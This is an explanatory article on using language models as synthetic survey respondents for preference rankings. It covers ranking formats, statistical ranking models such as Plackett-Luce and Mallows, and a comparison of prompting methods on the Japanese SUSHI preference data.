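# Using language models as synthetic survey respondents for preference rankings

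## Ranking surveys and synthetic respondents

A preference ranking is a list of options in the order a person prefers them. Political scientists, economists and market researchers use surveys to collect rankings of options such as candidates, policies, snacks and laptops. In recent years, some of them have begun giving the same surveys to large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and using the replies in place of human answers or alongside them. A language model prompted to answer a survey as a person would is called a synthetic respondent.

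Much of the interest in synthetic respondents comes from the prospect of saving money and time. *Aplaud* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) points out that surveys of people have become more expensive while fewer people answer them. The research firms YouGov and Kantar now offer synthetic answers, as do a number of start-ups. The simulated experiments in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) took minutes and cost very little. Synthetic respondents are also of interest because sometimes no human data is available. A firm that has to price or stock a new product, for example, has no sales history for it. *LLM-SAA* (Baek, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this situation by asking a model to imagine the customers. Synthetic respondents could also help in building AI systems. Developers commonly refine a language model with human feedback. People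 rate its outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. A synthetic rater that judged as people do could supply such ratings much more cheaply.

### Four ways to collect a ranking

Suppose a town wants to know how its residents rank a library, a pool and a skate park, and Ana, a resident, prefers them in that order. The town can ask her for the full ranking, or ask which option she prefers in each of the three possible pairs. It can ask only for her most and least preferred options, which is enough to determine the full order when there are three. Or it can ask her to rate each option from 1 to 5 and sort the ratings. Ratings of 5, 4 and 2 would give the correct order, but 5, 4 and 4 would leave the pool and the skate park tied.

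As the list grows, comparing every pair takes many more answers than rating each option. With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten options make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016), crowd workers judged ten paintings by giving star ratings, by assigning any positive whole number and by choosing within pairs. The first two formats took ten answers each, and the third took all 45. *Simple Surveys* (2019) ruled out a full ranking of a hundred items because it demands too much time and concentration, and used ratings and pairwise choices instead. A best-and-worst question is efficient for short lists. It determines the order of 2n − 3 pairs, which is five of six for four options but only 17 of 45 for ten.

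Each format also has different limitations. A full ranking doesn't show how strongly Ana prefers the library. Ratings show some of that strength but produce ties, and two people who like an option equally may rate it 4 and 3. Pairwise choices can be circular. If someone picks the library over the pool, the pool over the skate park and the skate park over the library, no ranking fits all three choices. To combine separate choices into one ranking, researchers usually need a statistical model such as Bradley-Terry or Plackett-Luce, which assigns each option a strength.

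### What a language model gives back

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. This conditional distribution is written p(next token | text so far). *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that "home" is more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come", but less likely after "Can you eat". To produce a reply, the software draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. It produces a ranking the same way, so the first option is already written before the model computes probabilities for the second.

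A language model's replies involve chance, so asking the same question many times yields a distribution of answers. Suppose a model is asked which project a town should build first, and it assigns probability 0.7 to the library, 0.2 to the pool and 0.1 to the skate park. In 100 runs, it will choose the library about 70 times. But the researcher also sets a temperature parameter, which sharpens or flattens the distribution. At temperature 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales, so the expected counts become roughly 91, 7 and 2. At 0, the model chooses the library every time. The spread of replies therefore depends partly on the temperature and need not resemble the spread of opinion in any real town.

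A language model's replies to a repeated question may vary less than people's answers do, although there is some reason to expect a resemblance. Horton and colleagues argue that a model is closer to a random number generator than to an average. A model trained on millions of reports of random draws between 0 and 1, they argue, would return any number in that range instead of settling on 0.5. Initial training does reward correct probabilities, but human feedback then rewards replies that raters like. The resemblance is hard to find in their own data. They gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model, one of six political outlooks and one of four price rises to judge, and collected 100 replies to each of the 24 combinations at temperature 1. In about half of the combinations, all 100 replies were the same. Any variety in those combinations had to come from changing the prompt, which is one reason researchers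 use persona conditioning, in which the prompt describes a person (age, sex, region, values) and asks the model to answer as that person.

### Simulated voters and *Homo silicus*

Argyle and colleagues set the pattern for persona conditioning. They took real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and turned each one's race, sex, age, ideology, party and other traits into a short first-person backstory. GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had released in 2020, then completed a sentence of the form "In 2016, I voted for". The researchers called the method silicon sampling. Its logic fits in one line:

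P(vote) = sum over backstories of P(vote | backstory) × P(backstory)

Internet text over-represents some kinds of people, so the mix of backstories a model generates won't match the population. Drawing the backstories from a representative survey corrects this. The model must still predict how a person with each backstory would answer, so the method is only as good as those predictions.

For 2012, the simulated Republican share of the two-party vote was 39.1%, against 40.4% among the survey's participants. For 2016 it was 43.2% against 47.7%, and for 2020 it was 47.2% against 41.2%. These averages are decent for a model whose prompt contained no survey answers beyond the person's traits, though the error grew to six points and changed direction. The simulated vote matched the real one for 97% of strong partisans in each of the three years, but for only 53% of independents in 2020, barely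 better than chance. Strong partisans were easy to predict because the backstory stated the person's party. The researchers reply that political scientists also find independents hard to predict. In another of their studies, the model filled in one survey answer from eleven others. They compared the associations between answers and expressly did not test whether the model matched individuals.

Horton brought the idea into economics under the name *Homo silicus*, a counterpart to *Homo economicus*, the rational agent of economic theory. One experiment reused a well-known survey question about a shop that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. In the original survey, 82% of Canadian respondents called this unfair or very unfair. GPT-4 with a left-leaning persona always agreed with that majority, while conservative and libertarian personas were more tolerant. Larger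 price rises were generally judged more harshly. Horton and colleagues present such simulations as closer to theory than to evidence. They are a cheap way to find ideas that might be worth testing, but the results still need to be confirmed with people.

Much of the later work has used richer descriptions of respondents. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) distinguishes simulations of a segment from "digital twins", which each simulate one person. Segment simulations use a handful of demographic traits, while twins use hundreds of the person's past answers or a long interview. Researchers can combine twins into any group, but they cannot break a segment down into its members.

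Researchers have also become more careful in looking for errors. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) divides a synthetic panel's error into two parts, the wrong people and the wrong answers. If the town's panel contains too many teenagers, reweighting can help. If the model exaggerates how much teenagers want a skate park, reweighting does not fix the error, and only human answers can reveal it. The paper also cites Bisbee and colleagues, who fitted the same regressions to real and synthetic election-survey data and found that 48% of the coefficients differed significantly. About a third of those had the opposite sign. Better models have not eliminated these differences. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares a quick and a slow way of producing silicon samples with OpenAI's GPT 5.4. The quick one did at least as well, but both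 still diverged meaningfully from the human sample. A review of 25 studies, cited in *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), found a good match for some outcomes and distorted groups for others.

### Average, spread and individuals

A claim that synthetic rankings "match" human ones can mean at least three things: that the method gets the average ranking right, that it gets the spread of rankings right, or that it predicts individual people's rankings. A method can do well on one and fail on the others, as the town's three options illustrate.

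In a hypothetical town, half of the residents rank library, pool, skate park. Another 20% rank pool, library, skate park, and the remaining 30% rank skate park, library, pool. The average positions are 1.5 for the library, 2.1 for the pool and 2.4 for the skate park, so the average order is library, pool, skate park. A synthetic panel in which every respondent returns that order gets the average order right but the spread wrong, because no respondent ranks the skate park first, as 30% of residents do. The panel also can't show which residents prefer which option, although its ranking happens to match that of half of them.

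To put numbers on such errors one needs a distance between rankings. The Kendall distance is the share of option pairs that two rankings put in opposite order. Between "library, pool, skate park" and "skate park, library, pool" two of the three pairs are reversed, so the distance is 2/3. Identical rankings are at distance 0, a complete reversal is at 1, and a ranking drawn at random is on average at 0.5 from any other. Kendall's tau expresses the same count as a correlation, the share of pairs in agreement minus the share in disagreement, which gives

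tau = 1 − 2 × Kendall distance.

Baek and colleagues, for example, had a model predict people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi from their age group, sex and places of residence. The predicted rankings had an average distance of 0.367 from the real ones, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.27 (1 − 2 × 0.367). The model ordered about 63% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

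Kendall distance compares two rankings. To compare two populations, researchers often use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the members of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. With rankings, Kendall distance can measure each move. In the uniform panel, 20% of the synthetic respondents have to move by 1/3 and 30% by 2/3, for an average of 0.267. The table compares that panel with two others, one in which the real mix of rankings is assigned to residents at random and one in which all six possible orders are equally common.

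| Synthetic panel | Average order | Wasserstein distance to the real spread | Average Kendall distance to the matching resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives the average order | Right | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| Real mix of rankings, handed out by lot | Right | 0 | 0.387 |
| All six orders equally common, handed out by lot | Three-way tie | 0.233 | 0.5 |

In these figures, pure noise has a better Wasserstein distance than the panel with the right average order, because random rankings are spread across all possible orders and so always have some real ranking close by. The panel with a perfect spread also scores worse on individuals than the panel of identical respondents, though neither contains any information about individuals. A low distance to the matching person can therefore come from giving everyone the popular answer. Baek and colleagues use a fairer test, which compares each prediction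 with its own person and with randomly chosen others. The persona has given the model information about the person only if the prediction is clearly closer to that person than to the others.

Real data show the same split. Kinzinger and Hartmann summarise an evaluation of digital twins by Peng and colleagues over 164 outcomes. On a scale where 1 means a twin's answer equals its human's, twins with a full personal history averaged 0.748, while a model with no personal information reached 0.734. The correlation across people, which measures whether the twins of high scorers also score high, was about 0.2, and in 154 of the 164 outcomes the twins' answers varied less than the humans'. These figures suggest that most of the apparent accuracy came from predicting the typical answer.

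### How well people agree with themselves

Even a perfect simulation would miss some answers, because people don't always answer the same question the same way twice. They change their minds, misread, or click through without thinking. Human self-consistency, the agreement between a person's own repeated answers, therefore limits how accurate any predictor can be. Researchers usually measure it by asking the question again after two weeks, then divide the model's accuracy by it. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe a study by Toubia and colleagues in which digital twins had an accuracy of about 0.72, or 0.88 after this division, which implies that participants matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time.

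The division is fair, but it raises the score of every method, including crude ones. Corrected accuracy on a general social survey was 0.83 for twins that Park and colleagues built from two-hour interviews, and 0.74 for a model given only demographic facts. The interviews therefore added nine points, much less than a reader might assume from the 0.83 alone.

Many surveys never ask a person the same question twice, so researchers can't directly measure how consistent the answers are. Ranking surveys sometimes offer a substitute, because a person may have answered in two formats. In the Japanese sushi survey used in *Population-Level Generative Modeling for Ranking Data* (2026), 5,000 people both ranked ten kinds of sushi and rated them on a five-point scale, so a researcher can sort each person's ratings and count the pairs on which the two orders disagree. This count mixes real inconsistency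 with the coarseness of the scale, which forces ties among ten items. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) uses a different approach for political surveys. For individuals, its bound on performance is the score of a conventional statistical predictor trained on the human answers. For groups, it repeatedly draws a third of the respondents to see how closely one human sample can be expected to match another.

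## Statistical models that link scores and rankings

People disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier answers, so even a short survey can produce dozens of different rankings. A statistical ranking model describes this variety by using a few numbers to assign a probability to every possible ranking. Researchers use these models to summarise rankings they have collected and to generate new ones. The most common are Bradley-Terry, Plackett-Luce and Mallows.

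### Bradley-Terry

The Bradley-Terry model deals with choices between two options. It gives each option a positive number, the worth parameter, and sets

P(i beats j) = worth of i / (worth of i + worth of j).

An option with worth 3 therefore beats an option with worth 1 in 75% of comparisons. Multiplying every worth by the same number leaves these chances unchanged, so only the ratios matter. Statisticians often work with the logarithm of the worth, which they call the utility. The formula then becomes

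P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(utility of i − utility of j))),

and only the differences matter. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the idea to Ernst Zermelo, who in 1929 called the parameters "playing strengths".

To fit the model by maximum likelihood, a researcher looks for the worths that make the observed choices most probable. Take 100 residents of the hypothetical town, of whom 50 rank library, pool, skate park, 20 rank pool, library, skate park and 30 rank skate park, library, pool. Split into pairs, their rankings give the library 80 wins out of 100 over the pool and 70 over the skate park, while the pool has 70 wins over the skate park. Zermelo's method starts with equal worths and repeatedly replaces each one with

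number of wins / sum over opponents of (number of comparisons / (own worth + opponent's worth)).

The library has 150 wins in total, the pool 90 and the skate park 60. Starting from worths of 1, one round gives 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6. With further rounds, the worths settle at 0.597, 0.245 and 0.158 when rescaled to add up to 1. Fang and colleagues also describe a newer rearrangement of the same equations that usually converges much faster.

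At the solution, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, but the predicted shares for individual pairs may not match the actual ones. Here the model predicts that the library beats the pool 71% of the time (actual 80%), the library beats the skate park 79% of the time (actual 70%), and the pool beats the skate park 61% of the time (actual 70%). The model has only two free numbers to reproduce three shares, and with ten options it has nine to reproduce 45. It also requires that if the library usually beats the pool and the pool usually beats the skate park, the library beats the skate park at least as often as it beats the pool. The town breaks that rule, as does any population whose majority preferences form a cycle.

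The Bradley-Terry model sometimes has no best fit. If an option wins every comparison, a larger worth always makes the data more probable, so its estimated worth grows without limit. A finite solution requires that, however one divides the options into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Synthetic respondents' answers can fail this condition because they can be as uniform as GPT-4's often were in the price-rise experiment by Horton and colleagues. Adding a penalty on large scores restores a solution, but the strength of the penalty then partly determines how far apart the scores are.

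### Plackett-Luce

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to full rankings. It picks the top option with probability proportional to worth, then picks the next from those that remain, and so on down the list. For three options,

P(A, B, C) = a / (a + b + c) × b / (b + c),

where a, b and c are the worths. With only two options it is the Bradley-Terry model, as Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, point out.

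Let A, B and C have utilities 2, 1 and 0. Their worths are exp(2) = 7.389, exp(1) = 2.718 and exp(0) = 1, which add up to 11.107. A comes first with probability 7.389/11.107 = 0.665. B then beats C with probability 2.718/3.718 = 0.731. The order A, B, C therefore has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. The reverse order, C, B, A, has probability 0.024, so about one simulated person in 40 gives it.

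Maximum likelihood works as before, except that each ranking now counts as a series of choices from a shrinking list. For the town, the fitted worths are 0.62 for the library, 0.26 for the pool and 0.12 for the skate park. They differ a little from the Bradley-Terry values because the Bradley-Terry fit wrongly treated the pairs from one person's ranking as independent.

### Mallows

The Mallows model has no scores. It starts from one central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the further they lie from it. In its usual form,

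P(ranking) = φ^d / Z,

where d is the number of option pairs in the opposite order from the central ranking (the Kendall distance before dividing by the number of pairs), φ is the dispersion, between 0 and 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. At φ = 1 all rankings are equally likely. As φ approaches 0, everyone gives the central ranking. Some papers use −log φ as the parameter, so a large value there means little variety.

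With three options, one ranking has no reversed pairs, two have one, two have two and one has three. For φ = 0.5,

Z = 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 + 0.125 = 2.625,

and the central ranking has probability 1/2.625 = 0.381. Each ranking with one reversed pair has probability 0.190, each with two has 0.095, and the complete reversal has 0.048.

*Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics* (Alimohammadi and Asgari, 2025) describes maximum likelihood for these models in two steps. A researcher first finds the central ranking with the smallest total distance to the observed rankings, then chooses the dispersion that makes the average distance under the model equal the average in the data. The central ranking can be found first because Z does not depend on it. With Kendall distance, finding the central ranking becomes very hard for long lists, but ten options have only 3,628,800 orders, and a computer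 can check them all. In the town, the central ranking is library, then pool, then skate park. The average number of reversed pairs is 0.8, which gives a dispersion of 0.43.

The table compares both fitted models with the residents.

| Ranking | Residents | Plackett-Luce | Mallows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library, pool, skate park | 50% | 43% | 43% |
| Pool, library, skate park | 20% | 22% | 19% |
| Skate park, library, pool | 30% | 8% | 8% |
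| Library, skate park, pool | 0% | 19% | 19% |
| Pool, skate park, library | 0% | 4% | 8% |
| Skate park, pool, library | 0% | 3% | 3% |

Both models get the most common ranking right, but they put the share of skate park enthusiasts at 8% instead of 30% and predict a large, nonexistent group that ranks the skate park second. These are the best possible fits for the two models, so more data from the same town would not help.

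### Fitting and generating

Fitting a model means estimating scores from rankings, and generating means producing rankings from scores. The two are easy to confuse because they use the same formula. *Population-Level Generative Modeling for Ranking Data* notes that statisticians have worked mostly on fitting rather than generating.

A language model can supply the input for fitting a statistical model to rankings or for generating rankings from one. For fitting, a researcher collects many synthetic rankings and uses them to estimate a score, or utility, for each option. For generating, the researcher asks the language model for verbalised scores, which are numbers it writes out to express how much a population likes each option. Fitting takes the scale of the scores from the data. The fitted utilities of A and B lie far apart if people nearly always agree that A beats B, and close together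 if people are divided. Generating starts without rankings, so the scale has to come from another source.

The scale of the utilities matters because the noise in sampling has a fixed size. A program can sample a ranking by adding a random number to each utility and sorting the results, instead of picking options one at a time. Min and Gomes (2026), in *Learning Unbiased Permutations via Flow Matching*, sample Plackett-Luce rankings this way, with random numbers from the Gumbel distribution. These have a standard deviation of about 1.28 whatever the utilities are. Adding 5 to every utility leaves the gaps between options unchanged, so it doesn't affect the order. Doubling every utility doubles the gaps while the noise stays the same, so fewer options change places. For options A, B and C, doubling utilities of 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 raises the probability of the ranking A, B, C from 0.486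 to 0.763.

Now suppose a language model places A at the top of whatever range the prompt offers, C at the bottom and B halfway between. The opinion is the same each time, but the simulated populations are not:

| Range in the prompt | Scores for A, B, C | Chance of the order A, B, C | Chance that C comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.315 | 0.186 |
| 0 to 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.486 | 0.090 |
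| 0 to 4 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.763 | 0.016 |
| 0 to 10 | 10, 5, 0 | 0.987 | 0.00005 |

When the scale runs from 0 to 1, almost one simulated person in five likes C best, compared with about one in 22,000 when it runs from 0 to 10. The average order is A, B, C in every row, so checking the average ranking would not reveal this difference. The diversity of the rankings depends partly on a formatting decision in the prompt, so it can't be read as the language model's estimate of how much people disagree.

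Using the scores directly as worths, without the exponential, does not solve the problem. Doubling the scores then leaves the ranking probabilities unchanged, but adding a constant changes them. For example, worths of 3, 2 and 1 give the order A, B, C a probability of 0.333. Adding 10 to each worth lowers that probability to 0.188, close to the 0.167 expected by chance.

A small amount of human data can set the scale, because only one number is missing. If 73% of a human sample prefer A to C, the utilities of A and C should be about 1 apart, so scores of 10, 5 and 0 need to be divided by 10. Rescaling corrects the overall amount of disagreement, but not scores that are in the wrong order or have the wrong relative gaps. A Mallows model also needs human data to set its dispersion, since a central ranking alone contains no information about it.

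### Real rankings of sushi

The standard test set for ranking models is SUSHI, which Toshihiro Kamishima published in 2003. In a commercial web survey, 5,000 people in Japan ranked the same ten kinds of sushi: tuna, fatty tuna, tuna roll, egg, squid, shrimp, sea eel, sea urchin, salmon roe and cucumber roll. The data also include each person's sex, age group and the regions where they lived in childhood and at the time of the survey. *Modeling Preferences* (2023) adds that the ratings in the survey were optional and that respondents generally gave only a few. Any check of people's rankings against their own ratings therefore has to use incomplete data.

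Researchers still use the sushi survey data. *Estimation, Prediction, and Assortment Optimization for Markov Chain Choice Models* (2026), for example, treats the respondents as customers. The survey didn't let respondents choose to eat no sushi, so the paper has to add that option artificially to simulate sales.

Neither basic model describes the 5,000 respondents well. In *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment*, Mao, Azari Soufiani and colleagues (2013) fitted both and compared the predicted and actual shares of people who put one kind above the other for every pair. The Mallows model systematically overestimated some shares and underestimated others. Plackett-Luce was more flexible, but its errors were still significant. A third model, which gives each kind its own average utility and spread, came much closer. It has only 20 parameters, so overfitting to 5,000 rankings doesn't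 plausibly explain the better fit.

That better model also helps explain the trouble with the Mallows model. It estimates that fatty tuna ranks above tuna for 69% of people, and tuna above shrimp for only 55%. A Mallows model gives every pair of neighbours in the central ranking the same split, 1/(1 + φ), because swapping two neighbours always reverses exactly one pair. If fatty tuna, tuna and shrimp are neighbours in that ranking, the model will miss at least one of the two figures by about seven percentage points or more, whatever the dispersion. *Clustered Mallows Model* (2024) finds a related problem among the 280 respondents who grew up in the Tohoku region. They appear indifferent between some kinds of sushi, but a standard Mallows model has to rank one kind above the other.

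### What one list of scores cannot express

Plackett-Luce and Mallows models can both misrepresent a population with opposed tastes. If half of a population ranks A, B, C and the other half ranks C, B, A, the best-fitting Plackett-Luce model gives A and C a worth of 1 each and B a worth of 1.41. It predicts that B is the favourite of 41% of people, although B is nobody's favourite, and it gives the two rankings that people hold a probability of only 17% each. The Mallows model does no better. Every central ranking is equally far from the population on average, so the best fit makes all six orders equally likely.

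Min and Gomes prove that this failure is general. Under Plackett-Luce, if an option with a lower score stands directly above one with a higher score, swapping the two always makes the ranking more probable. Repeated swaps therefore lead from any ranking to the order of the scores, with the probability rising at each step, so the model has a single peak and cannot represent two opposite camps. In simulations, they generated populations around two exactly reversed rankings and counted how many of the fitted model's rankings lay unusually far from both. The share of such rankings exceeded the true share by 16 percentage points with six options, 31 with eight and 46 with ten.

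An option can also be polarising when the population doesn't split into distinct groups. In the sushi data, Mao and colleagues estimate the largest spread for sea urchin, which some people love and others find disgusting, and the smallest for tuna roll, which most people find acceptable. Plackett-Luce adds the same amount of noise to every option, so a single score has to determine both how often sea urchin comes first and how often it comes last. If the score is raised to match how often people rank it first, the model underestimates how often they rank it last.

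The Plackett-Luce model can't represent tastes that go together. If people who love sea urchin also tend to love salmon roe, then knowing someone's favourite should change the prediction for second place. Under Plackett-Luce, knowing the favourite only removes it from the list, and the odds between any two remaining options stay the same. If salmon roe has twice the worth of egg, it is twice as likely as egg to come second, both among people who put sea urchin first and among people who put cucumber roll first. Giving each option its own spread doesn't solve this, because the model still draws the options' utilities independently.

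### Mixture models

A mixture model handles such cases by treating the population as several groups, each with its own scores or central ranking. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) defines the version with scores. The probability of a ranking is an average over the groups, weighted by their size:

P(ranking) = sum over groups of (group's share × P(ranking | group's worths)).

Two groups of equal size with reversed scores can reproduce the population split between the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A arbitrarily closely. Groups can also capture correlated tastes. If one group gives high scores to both sea urchin and salmon roe, someone who loves sea urchin probably belongs to that group and probably likes salmon roe too.

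Researchers usually fit mixtures by alternating between two calculations, because nobody knows who belongs to which group. The program starts with provisional scores for each group and uses them to compute the probability that each person belongs to each group. It then refits each group's scores, weighting each person by that probability, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. The same procedure works for language-model answers, as in the moral dilemmas discussed later.

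Adding groups never worsens the fit to the existing data, but it makes the groups harder to interpret. According to Fang and colleagues, a Plackett-Luce mixture for n options is not fully identifiable once it has (n + 1)/2 groups or more, so different sets of groups can predict exactly the same rankings. This problem starts at two groups for three options and at six groups for ten options, although with six groups and ten options it affects only exceptional combinations of scores. Software bugs can also affect the results. *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model* (2014) divided the SUSHI respondents into six groups with a Mallows mixture. *BayesMallows* (2019), which describes a software package for such models, obtained somewhat different results and traced the difference to a bug in how the earlier analysis sampled the group sizes.

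The gain in accuracy is nevertheless large. Min and Gomes trained several models on 4,000 SUSHI respondents and had each model generate rankings for the other 1,000 from their personal attributes. The table gives the errors in the resulting population figures. The last row uses the 4,000 real training rankings as the prediction, which shows how much error comes from sampling alone.

| Source of rankings | Favourite kind | Pairwise shares | Ordered top three |
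|---|---|---|---|
| Single Plackett-Luce | 0.169 | 0.038 | 0.479 |
| Mixture of four Plackett-Luce models | 0.070 | 0.021 | 0.382 |
| Real training respondents | 0.035 | 0.012 | 0.295 |

The errors for the favourite and the top three are the share of people whose answer would have to change for the two distributions to match. With a single Plackett-Luce model, 17% would need a different favourite. The mixture reduces that to 7% and closes about three quarters of the gap to real respondents. For pairwise preferences, the single model is off by an average of 3.8 percentage points and the mixture by 2.1. The "single" model can produce a different score list for each combination of attributes, so its errors are not those of one list for all of Japan. This model also went through its training data 320 times, so overfitting may account for some of its error.

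*Population-Level Generative Modeling for Ranking Data* treats each person as a blend of a few taste types rather than as a member of one group. It learns how the blends vary across the population and generates new people from that distribution. With four types, 1,000 generated rankings had a pairwise error of 0.044, compared with 0.059 and 0.133 for two neural-network alternatives. The paper squares the errors before averaging them, so its figures aren't comparable with those in the table.

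Describing the population better brings almost no improvement in predictions for individuals. In Min and Gomes's test, the average Kendall's tau between a generated ranking and the respondent's own was 0.149 for the single Plackett-Luce model and 0.155 for the mixture. Another neural model had the highest value, 0.274, which is about what the language model achieved on sushi in Baek and colleagues' test. But this neural model gave everyone with the same attributes its single best ranking, so its error for the favourite kind was 0.365, more than twice that of the single Plackett-Luce model.

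## Sushi preferences in Japan

Statistical models of the SUSHI data learn from thousands of real rankings. In February 2026, Baek and colleagues tested how close a language model can come with only six rankings to learn from, or none. They took the first 600 of the 5,000 respondents as their target population and had four models produce synthetic rankings of the same ten kinds of sushi. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and Mistral Large 3 from the French company Mistral.

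Kamishima's survey also collected rankings from a longer list of a hundred kinds of sushi, according to *Sushi Data (00014)* (2014), an entry in PrefLib, an online library of preference data. Baek and colleagues used the rankings of ten kinds, which they downloaded from Kamishima's website rather than from PrefLib. According to PrefLib, its copy contained a conversion error until January 2016, which may have affected older studies that used it.

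### What the prompts contain

Every prompt begins with the same background, which explains that the study concerns Japanese consumers' sushi preferences and describes the ten kinds of sushi: whether each is a roll, whether it is seafood, which of twelve ingredient groups it belongs to, how heavy it tastes, how often people eat it, how easy it is to find, and how expensive it is on a scale from 0 to 6. The human respondents had a simpler task. *Estimation, Prediction, and Assortment Optimization for Markov Chain Choice Models* reports that they saw the ten kinds on a screen and were then asked to rank them.

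Even the prompts without example rankings give the models some information about human behaviour, because the background includes how often people eat each kind of sushi. This is evidence of how much people like it, especially for a reader who also knows its price and how many shops sell it. These prompts omit the age of the survey answers, which are more than twenty years old, so a model may well describe more recent Japanese tastes.

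After the background, Baek and colleagues asked for rankings in four ways. In the simplest, they asked the model to simulate one Japanese respondent and give one ranking. They sent this prompt repeatedly, so any variety in the replies had to come from the model's random sampling of tokens.

The persona prompt adds a description of a real respondent to the same request. The description includes the person's sex, age group (one of six, from 15–19 to 60 and over), and current prefecture, region and half of the country (east or west). It also includes where the person lived as a child, if the survey recorded that. The personas came from respondents outside the target 600.

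In the batch prompt, the model writes 30 rankings in a single reply. These rankings can't be statistically independent, even with an instruction to make them "independent", because the model predicts each new ranking from text that includes the earlier ones. The earlier rankings could help the model avoid repeating itself, or they could lead it to fall into a pattern.

The last prompt asks the language model for verbalised scores, a "utility" between 0 and 5 for each of the ten kinds of sushi. A Plackett-Luce model then turns these scores into as many rankings as the researcher wants. With this prompt, the language model describes the whole population instead of answering as an individual.

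All four prompts tell the model to explain its reasoning before giving the final answer, which probably affects how much the replies vary. For instance, if the model usually starts by explaining that fatty tuna is popular and cucumber roll is plain, much of the ranking is decided before the model writes it.

Each of the four prompts also has a few-shot version, which adds six real rankings from people outside the target group. Four prompts, with and without examples, in four language models make 32 combinations. For each one, the researchers built 20 synthetic panels and averaged the results. The panels were not all the same size:

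| Source of rankings | What the researchers generated | Rankings in each panel |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | A pool of 600 rankings | 200 from the pool |
| One per persona | A pool of 600 rankings, each for a different persona | 200 from the pool |
| Batch | 20 replies with 30 rankings each | 50 draws from one reply |
| Verbalised scores | 20 lists of ten scores | 200 generated from one list |
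| Uniform random | A pool of 600 random rankings | 200 from the pool |
| Real people | Nothing; they drew from the 600 respondents | 5, 15 or 30 |

The few-shot versions used five sets of six examples, with four panels per set. When the model gave one ranking at a time, the pool for each set contained 300 rankings instead of 600.

### Distances from the real population

Baek and colleagues scored each panel by its Wasserstein distance from the 600 real rankings. Each synthetic ranking represents an equal share of the population, so in a panel of 200 the calculation matches each one with three people. A distance of 0.20 means a person and their matched ranking disagree, on average, on nine of the 45 pairs.

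| Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| One at a time, six examples | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| One per persona | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| One per persona, six examples | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Batch | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Batch, six examples | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Verbalised scores | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
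| Verbalised scores, six examples | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

For comparison, uniform random rankings had a distance of 0.23. Panels of 5, 15 and 30 real people had distances of 0.29, 0.24 and 0.19.

Verbalised scores without examples did best or tied for best in three of the four models, and in GPT-4o only the version with examples beat them. The distances for scores without examples barely differed between models, whereas those for single rankings ranged from 0.23 to 0.31. GPT-4o, the oldest of the four models, did best at single rankings. Personas removed that advantage, lowering the distance by 0.05 to 0.08 in the other three models and raising it by 0.01 in GPT-4o.

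The paper states that random rankings have the smallest Wasserstein distance of all, but this is true only of the methods in the accompanying chart (two GPT-4o prompts, the random rankings, and the panels of 5 and 15 real people). Even in that chart, GPT-4o's single rankings tie with random ones at two decimals. In the full results, 10 of the 32 combinations do better than random, three tie with it and 19 do worse. Seven of the ten use verbalised scores. It is still puzzling that random rankings, which contain no information about sushi, beat most of the synthetic panels.

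### Why random rankings do well

The puzzle also arises with three options. Suppose half of a population ranks A, B, C and the other half ranks C, B, A. A large panel of random rankings contains all six possible orders in equal shares. Two of the six are the real rankings, and they can stay where they are. The other four are each one swap away from a real ranking:

- B, A, C and A, C, B each become A, B, C if one pair changes places.
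- B, C, A and C, A, B each become C, B, A if one pair changes places.

One swap reverses one of the three pairs, a distance of 1/3. Two thirds of the panel have to move that far, so the Wasserstein distance is 2/3 × 1/3 ≈ 0.22.

If every synthetic respondent gives the ranking A, B, C, half of the panel's rankings can stay as they are and the other half must have all three pairs reversed, so the distance is 0.5. The distance is also 0.5 if they all give a compromise such as B, A, C, because every order is equally far from this population on average. A panel that perfectly reproduces one camp's ranking therefore scores more than twice as badly as random rankings.

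In a panel of 200 random rankings of ten options, most people have one fairly close to their own, even though there are 3,628,800 possible orders. A single random ranking differs from a given person's on an average of 22.5 of the 45 pairs, with a standard deviation of about 5.6. The closest of 200 differs on about eight pairs, a distance of 0.18. Baek and colleagues measured a somewhat larger distance, 0.23, because each ranking had to represent exactly three people, so not everyone could have their closest one.

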